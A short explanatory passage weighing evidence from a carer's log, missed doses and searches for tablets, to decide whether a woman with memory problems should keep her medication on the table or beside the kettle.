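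The missed dose doesn't prove much by itself. If Ruth normally forgot one morning in 25, she would still have a 44 percent chance of getting through 20 days without a mistake, and a 15 percent chance of at least one mistake in any four days. But Friday was the only morning she ate breakfast alone. On the other three mornings, the carer's presence may have reminded her, so they are weaker evidence that the table worked.

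The searches are stronger evidence. Ruth searched for the tablets six times in the four days they were on the table, with no sign of a decline, and once in the three days they were beside the kettle. That last search was the carer's fault, because the card saying that the tablets were on the table was still on the counter on Saturday, and Ruth followed it. Alzheimer Scotland advises removing out-of-date reminders for this reason.

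The carer probably missed some searches in both places, and three days is a short time. But the table's only advantage was that it kept the bottles away from splashes, and a small tray beside the kettle can do that too. The log therefore supports leaving the bottles in their old place, with the tray under them if Ruth wants it. If the searches had stopped by Thursday and she had taken her tablets on Friday without anyone there, she could reasonably have kept the bottles on the table for the rest of the week and then decided which place she liked better.
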